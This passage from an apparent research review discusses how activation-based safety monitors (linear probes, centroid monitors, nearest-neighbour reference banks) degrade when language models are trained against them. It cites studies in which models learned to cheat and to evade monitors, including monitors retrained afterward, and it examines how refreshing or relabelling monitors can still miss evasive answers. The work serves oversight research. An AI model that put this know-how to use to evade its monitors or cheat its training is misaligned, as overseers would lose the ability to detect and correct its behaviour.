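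In runs where the model learned to cheat, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy over training. In the other runs, accuracy changed little or improved. This difference may be a sign of evasion, but the researchers caution that there were too few runs to be sure. They didn't report retraining any probes, so it is unclear whether new ones would have caught the cheating that the old ones missed.

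### When a retrained monitor isn't enough

*Neural Chameleons* shows that fine-tuning can produce language models that evade monitors never seen in training, including monitors fitted after the fine-tuning. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that monitors refitted to a changed model's ordinary activations still caught only about 15% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate.

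The second result seems to conflict with that of Wehner and Fritz, whose retrained probes reached an AUROC of 0.926 or more after preference training that used probes. The metrics differ, and a high AUROC can go with low recall, but the difference in the new monitors' training data is more important. Wehner and Fritz fitted and tested theirs on the same kind of toxic response, so the probes learned from examples of toxicity in the changed network. A monitor fitted only to ordinary activations learns nothing from the activations that occur during evasion. The purpose of training also differed, since Wehner and Fritz were trying to reduce toxicity and any evasion would have been a side effect.

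Good results on ordinary text are therefore weaker evidence of a retrained monitor's ability to detect misbehavior than they appear. A convincing test uses examples in which the fine-tuned network misbehaves and the old monitor misses it. Researchers have to find those examples without relying on the old monitor.

### Stored averages and reference banks

No published study appears to train a language model against a plain centroid monitor or a nearest-neighbor vote. *Steering RL Training* describes trying a probe built from class averages before choosing logistic regression, but reports no training runs with the class-average probe.

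The closest evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which also used sets of 16 probes that flag an activation if any one of them does. With linear probes, the benign region of such a set has up to 16 flat sides. When frozen, these sets failed in much the same way as a single probe, so the more complicated boundary gave no visible protection. A monitor with one benign prototype and 16 harmful ones has the same kind of benign region, although its sides lie halfway between prototypes, so frozen prototypes would probably fail too.

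If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same vector c, a linear probe's score changes by w · c for every text. The score of a centroid monitor with two averages and Euclidean distance also changes by a constant. The order of the scores stays the same, so a new threshold should repair either monitor.

This repair does not work for a nearest-neighbor monitor. In the shifted example with k = 1 and the old reference bank, the closest stored example to each of the five activations is benign, so they all get the same score and AUROC falls to 0.5. A one-class monitor should fail more visibly, by raising false alarms. If it flags anything more than 2 units from the old benign average at (1, 0), it now flags both benign activations, which are 4 and 6 units away.

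Real training updates do more than shift activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map that rotates, stretches and shifts activations restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map required no labels, only the same texts run through the network before and after the additional training. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. The same kind of map should also restore the stored averages used by centroid monitors and the reference banks used by nearest-neighbor monitors, but the study tested it only on probes.

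The token position a monitor reads probably matters too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship degraded little after ordinary post-training when they read activations within the text, but degraded more at the position where the answer forms. If post-training affects centroid and nearest-neighbor monitors in the same way, centroids and stored activations taken from the prompt should stay useful longer than those taken just before the reply.

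An operator who has kept the original texts can refresh a monitor by running them through the new network. This took eight seconds for kNNGuard's 100 examples. At that rate, a bank of 65,000 examples would take almost an hour and a half, and refreshing it after each of 50 training steps would take three days. A centroid monitor could use a much smaller sample, because an average can be estimated from few examples.

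The old labels remain correct if they describe the text, such as whether a request is harmful. They don't cover new kinds of misbehavior in the changed network's own answers, so someone has to label those. The old monitor can't label them, because it would give a benign label to any answer that evades it. Labeling also takes more work as training makes misbehavior rarer. Finding 50 toxic examples requires labeling about 360 responses if 14% are toxic, but 5,000 if only 1% are.

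Wrong labels should affect the two kinds of monitor differently. Suppose a tenth of the examples stored as benign are typical harmful ones. The benign average moves a tenth of the way toward the harmful average, so the centroid monitor's boundary moves by only 5% of the distance between them. A nearest-neighbor monitor with k = 1 passes activations close to any mislabeled example. If the answers that evaded the old monitor have similar activations, the monitor would keep passing them after its bank is refreshed.

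A hard nearest-neighbor vote has zero gradient almost everywhere, so it can't serve as a useful gradient penalty. But ranking answers requires only the monitor's verdicts, so the kind of evasion that Cundy and Gleave observed should also be possible against a vote.

A nearest-neighbor monitor may be most useful here as a held-out check, because with a refreshed reference bank it could still work even if training had merged the class averages. No one appears to have tried this on a language model trained to evade a linear probe.
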